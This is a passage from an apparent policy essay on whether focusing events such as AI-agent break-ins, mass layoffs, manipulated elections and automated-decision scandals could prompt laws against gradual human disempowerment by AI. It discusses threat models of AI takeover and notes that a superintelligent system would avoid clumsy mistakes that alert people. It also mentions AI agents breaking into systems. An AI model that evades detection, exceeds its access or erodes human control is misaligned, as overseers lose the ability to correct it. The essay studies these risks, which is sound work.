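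| **Victims or allies with political weight** | Yes: parents, with support from both parties | Yes: including politicians themselves | Mixed: concern in both parties, but a reluctant White House |

Binding laws have so far followed harms to the safety and dignity of identifiable people, especially children. The remedies were narrow, and the largest companies could accept them without changing how they develop their most advanced models. The break-ins began the most suddenly of the three, but they have no human victim whom the public knows and no agreed remedy. Members of Congress have proposed audits, liability for developers, shutdown powers and a ban on superintelligence, and each would require a different law. Several would slow the companies down, which the White House has opposed because it wants the United States to lead in AI.

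The break-ins have also had much less time to lead to laws. California passed its first chatbot law about twenty months after Setzer died, but by early December 2026 fewer than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Birkland usually looks for an effect within two years, a period that will end in July 2028. One party will control both houses of the new Congress and have several drafts ready, as in New York in 1913, when the legislature passed most of its factory laws. But that party will share power with a president who prefers voluntary measures.

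## Whether gradual disempowerment by AI would produce focusing events

The break-ins by AI agents had dates, targets and companies to blame, yet by early December 2026 they had led to no binding law. Gradual disempowerment might give legislators even less to respond to. Some researchers fear that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, while every institution keeps running and most people get richer.

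### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, customs need people to pass them on, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law willingly. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. If AI can do the work, make the purchases and run the offices, institutions lose a reason to serve people. Deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike is little threat to an employer who can replace the strikers with software.

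Competition alone can cause gradual disempowerment, without a sudden takeover or any AI system disobeying anyone. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Losses of human influence in the economy can also spread to politics. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules, and a government that supports people whom AI has put out of work no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

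"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative version, people may be wealthier than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. This version is much less likely to alarm anyone, because economic growth would be strong, crime might fall and public services might improve.

Retired people do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence, which is a counterexample to the claim that people lose influence when their work is no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in states that still need everyone else's work. No country has ever stopped needing the work of most of its people, so nobody can check which view is right.

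Writers also disagree about who would gain the influence that people lose. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the economist Tyler Cowen believes that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act independently because this is more efficient. If Cowen is right, most people could still lose influence, but they would have identifiable owners to blame.

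### When the events would come

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The decisive path is an abrupt, large-scale event, while on the accumulative path smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse. She illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and insecurity, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

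On the decisive path, the first unmistakable event may also be the last, leaving legislatures no chance to respond. The accumulative path contains many earlier events that could each lead to a law, but they are small and look manageable. The large event comes at the end, when it is too late to respond. Kasirzadeh's diagram of this path also shows partial recoveries, which could persuade people that the danger has passed.

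Gradual disempowerment is an even harder case because it needs no triggering event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Citizens would still vote and ministers would still sign laws, so there might be no identifiable day when control passed to machines.

### The economy

The most likely visible event in the economy is a mass layoff, in which a famous employer dismisses tens of thousands of people and says that AI will do their work. The victims would be easy to see as a group, and the employer would have named AI as the cause. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that what the public believes about a layoff matters more than its true cause. A layoff could therefore become a focusing event even if AI had little to do with it.

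But firms can also cut staff by not hiring. People who never got a job have no former colleagues to protest with, and may not know that AI is the reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in some skills even before AI can replace them, which would be even harder to notice.

Rising wages could also give false reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Workers would be getting raises while they still had the most power to demand a law. The collapse might be abrupt enough to become a focusing event, but by then workers would have much less to bargain with.

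Laws that follow layoffs tend to deal with the dismissal itself. After years of factory closures, the US Congress passed a law in 1988 that requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Notice helps people find other work, but it doesn't increase employers' need for their labor.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas, stories and practices. Until now these have depended on people to survive, so practices that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it. If AI systems create and spread most of what people read, watch and believe, harmful ideas could survive without that check. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point of disempowerment because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

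*Memetic Capture* also claims that social media algorithms have already proved able to shift elections, but the evidence is mixed. In a large experiment around the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in political polarisation.

The most likely focusing event for gradual disempowerment is a manipulated election. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok for the candidate who had come first. The debate that followed was mainly about foreign interference, campaign money and the platform's duties. A similar scandal involving AI would probably lead to rules against deception, which would hardly affect people who get their news, advice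 and companionship from AI because they like it.

A culture can also lose influence while it appears to thrive. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences even though their cultures are marginal within modern states. If human culture lost influence in the same way, there might be more human art than ever and no obvious victim.

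### The state

Officials can use discretion, soldiers can refuse orders, and taxpayers can stop cooperating. AI could weaken all of these checks. The most likely focusing event is a wrongful automated decision that harms many people at once.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after an algorithm had marked them as high-risk. The scandal had sympathetic victims, a clear breach of norms and a culprit. The state promised compensation, and in 2022 it launched a public register of government algorithms.

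These reforms are useful, but they respond to failed automation. A system that makes fewer mistakes than human officials would cause fewer scandals and give the state more reason to do without officials. The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore greatest when automation succeeds.

### Scoring the underlying losses

Kulveit and colleagues don't link their three channels to particular focusing events, so the pairings above are conjecture. The scores below are also conjecture, and they apply the six conditions to the gradual loss of influence rather than to the focusing event.

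| Condition | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt onset** | No, unless wages collapse suddenly | No | No |
| **Victims whom people can see together** | Partly: dismissed workers, but not those whom firms never hire | No: almost everyone, slightly | Partly: people whom a system wrongs, but not citizens in general |
| **A traceable cause** | Partly: many firms, each with other reasons to cut staff | No: AI is one influence among many | Partly: a single error, but not declining dependence on citizens |
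| **A breached norm** | Weak: replacing workers with machines is legal and familiar | Partly: people object to deception, but not to entertainment they chose | Partly: people expect a human hearing |
| **A feasible remedy** | Partly: redistribution can replace income, but not bargaining power | Weak: labels help, but limits on speech are unpopular | Partly: human review, if reviewers can really disagree |
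| **Victims or allies with political weight** | Yes now, less later | Yes now, less later | Yes now, less later |

A protective law needs a traceable cause and a feasible remedy, and none of the three losses clearly has either. Similarly, leaded petrol made headlines when it poisoned refinery workers, but not for its much larger harm to the public.

Each step would also bring benefits, such as cheaper services for customers, faster diagnoses for patients and a smaller backlog at a ministry. A law to preserve human influence would have to take some of these benefits away, and Downs's cycle suggests that public enthusiasm would fade once people realised this. There may also be no single culprit, since thousands of organisations would each have made a legal and sensible decision.

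### Acute incidents may lead only to laws on acute harms

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an AI incident that does limited harm and prompts governments to act before something worse happens. Besides having the features in Birkland's definition, it has to come early enough, and surprise people enough to change their minds. People have to blame AI, whether or not AI was responsible. Their anger also has to lead to limits on AI, which is far from certain. After a cyberattack by an AI system, for instance, a government may decide it needs more AI to defend itself.

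A mass layoff would probably do better than a cyberattack on blame and anger, because the employer would have named AI as the cause and few of the people dismissed would ask for more of it. It might do worse on surprise, since people have heard predictions of mass unemployment for years. (This assessment is also conjecture.)

Even a successful warning shot might produce the wrong law. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues this about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. A superintelligent system would be unlikely to make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond, so any clear disaster would probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue for building better AI to defend against pandemics.

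The laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes are consistent with this argument, since none of them limits how much of the economy or the state AI can take over. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and claims that attention to vivid but minor problems is the main cause of disempowerment. It argues that selective outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. This explanation is theoretical, and each step could fail.

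A narrow event can also lead to broad law, as the Triangle fire did in New York. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that the US government responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials already wanted to remove. The outcome depends heavily on who has a proposal ready. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, so advocates would have much less to propose after an event than Kefauver did in 1962.

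The August 2025 supplement also described the world's response to earlier warning signs as more or less a "collective shrug". That judgement is now partly out of date, because the break-ins of 2026 led to inquiries, bills and pauses in training. But near misses can also reassure people. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* points out that some people treat the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never likely.

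### Whether people would still have the power to respond

Public anger becomes law because legislators need votes, employers need workers and newspapers need readers. Garment workers had leverage in 1909 partly because the factories stood idle without them. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the groups that have turned past disasters into laws. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* adds that political groups already see different versions of reality online, which makes it harder for any event to alarm them all.

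An invented example shows why timing would matter. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a law changes when pressure reaches 10 units, and that an event now creates 15. Suppose also that people's leverage over lawmakers falls by 5 per cent a year, so the same anger counts for less:

$$P_t = 15 \times 0.95^t$$

Here $P_t$ is the pressure that reaches lawmakers if the event happens in year $t$. The law changes if the event happens in year 7, when $P_t$ is about 10.5 units, but not in year 8, when it is just under 10. By year 20, an event would have to create about 28 units of pressure, nearly twice the original amount, to change the law.

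The result reverses if the events grow quickly enough. If leverage falls by 5 per cent a year, events that grow by more than about 5.3 per cent a year become more likely over time to change the law. Much of the disagreement is about which rate is higher, and nobody has measured either.

People without leverage of their own can still win protection. Children can't vote and rarely work, yet they have been the main beneficiaries of AI laws so far. But they have parents and politicians to act for them. If almost everyone lost influence together, the only people left with the power to help might be the owners of AI systems, who would have the least reason to do so.

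Lost influence also matters less if people can recover it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic means of restoring influence remains. So a focusing event could still lead to effective laws after people had lost a lot of power, as long as courts, elections and unions still worked well enough to use.

### Reasons to expect a reaction

Jedlička mainly objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the feedback that slows it down when people interpret what is happening to them, form groups and fight back. He thinks skilled professionals may organise against AI more effectively than earlier workers did against machines. He cites the Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, which fought for rules on AI in 2023.

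The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, protest and cultural norms, but they mostly explain why competition and surveillance would defeat them. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. In one of his own examples, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Parliament responded in 1812 by making this punishable by death. It did not create a factory inspectorate until 1833.

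He also expects AI to create its own supporters. People whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc to defend the industry, much as Cleveland's factory workers once tolerated a filthy river.

The November 2026 exit poll suggests that public suspicion of AI may already affect how people vote. This suspicion could help reformers, because people who already distrust a technology are quick to blame it. But it might also make AI an easy issue in Culpepper and Lee's sense, one on which voters interpret every new scandal according to opinions they already hold.

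Speed is another reason to expect visible shocks. Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years, since the word contrasts the process with an overnight takeover. If millions of people lost their jobs in the same two years, the losses would be hard to overlook. But rapid change would also leave little time to legislate, and even New York's factory laws took three years.

Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička expects European labour and welfare rules to produce a different path from the American one. A country that automated early could then serve as a warning to others, as the European thalidomide cases did for the US Congress. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that restrict AI may fall behind economically, which would leave the most powerful economies in the states whose people had lost the most influence.

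Finally, a minor event can have some of the political effect of a disaster if it becomes a symbol of a larger problem. A small fire on the Cuyahoga River came to stand for a century of pollution, and one town, family or dismissed worker could come to stand for the loss of human influence. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that a concrete incident also makes it easier to ask politicians to act, because they can respond to a failure that has already happened instead of a possible future one. Campaigners can prepare for such an incident, but they can't choose when it happens or whether anyone notices.

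### Using indicators instead of events

Statistics could reveal a gradual loss of human influence even if no single event did. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be a striking sign of such a loss. They also suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular culture that people create and the complexity of legislation.

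Other researchers are looking for earlier signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of AI assistants for patterns in which the assistant displaces the user's own judgement. It suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work reflects human values less well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until they had already given up authority, and proposes tracking control over time.

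The measurements would be difficult to interpret. A doctor who follows an AI system's advice in 95 per cent of cases may have an excellent assistant or may have stopped thinking, and we couldn't tell which from the percentage alone. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an open research question. Mowshowitz raises the more practical problem that people could measure a loss of influence without knowing how to stop it.

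In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should pass laws to collect evidence before they know how serious the risks are. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules sooner.

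Waiting for a disaster before regulating is an extreme form of waiting for evidence. Casper and colleagues warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Gradual disempowerment fits both descriptions. They also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

Their 15 proposals include registers of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would produce information about developers, but human influence would decline mainly at the employers, media companies and government departments that use AI. Regular reports on how people use a system after its release would help most. To measure disempowerment, governments would probably also have to ask large organisations which decisions they had handed over to AI.

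Casper and colleagues consider the burden of process rules such as registration practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's internal control requirements were also process rules in this sense, and they were expensive for small companies. The proposals largely avoid this problem where they apply only to the most advanced systems, but a duty on ordinary employers to report their use of AI would not avoid it.

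Governments can pass such laws without a disaster, as the EU did with the AI Act. Getting legislators to act on the resulting figures is harder. One possible model is the German governing parties' promise to legislate if voluntary due diligence failed. A legislature could similarly commit to holding a vote if labour's share of income fell below a set level. Nobody has tested this approach on a loss of human influence, and a later legislature could cancel the commitment.

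### Observations that would favour each side

The observations below would help show whether focusing events can protect people from gradual disempowerment. The choice of observations is conjecture, and none would settle the question alone.

| What to watch | Evidence that events will not be enough | Evidence that events can work |
|---|---|---|
| **Large layoffs that employers attribute to AI** | Laws cover only notice, retraining and compensation | Laws also preserve workers' bargaining power or control over decisions |
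| **Labour's share of income** | It falls for years with little debate | An early fall leads to hearings and bills |
| **Scandals over automated decisions** | New rules only make the systems more accurate | New rules let people challenge and overrule them |
| **Strikes over AI** | Employers replace the strikers | Strikers win limits that last |
| **Time from an AI incident to a binding law** | It grows as AI spreads | It stays the same or shrinks |

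A long period without a focusing event would be weak evidence for either side, because people could be losing influence without noticing or not losing it at all. Only independent measurements of human influence could distinguish the two, and they would need to start early enough to record a normal level for comparison.
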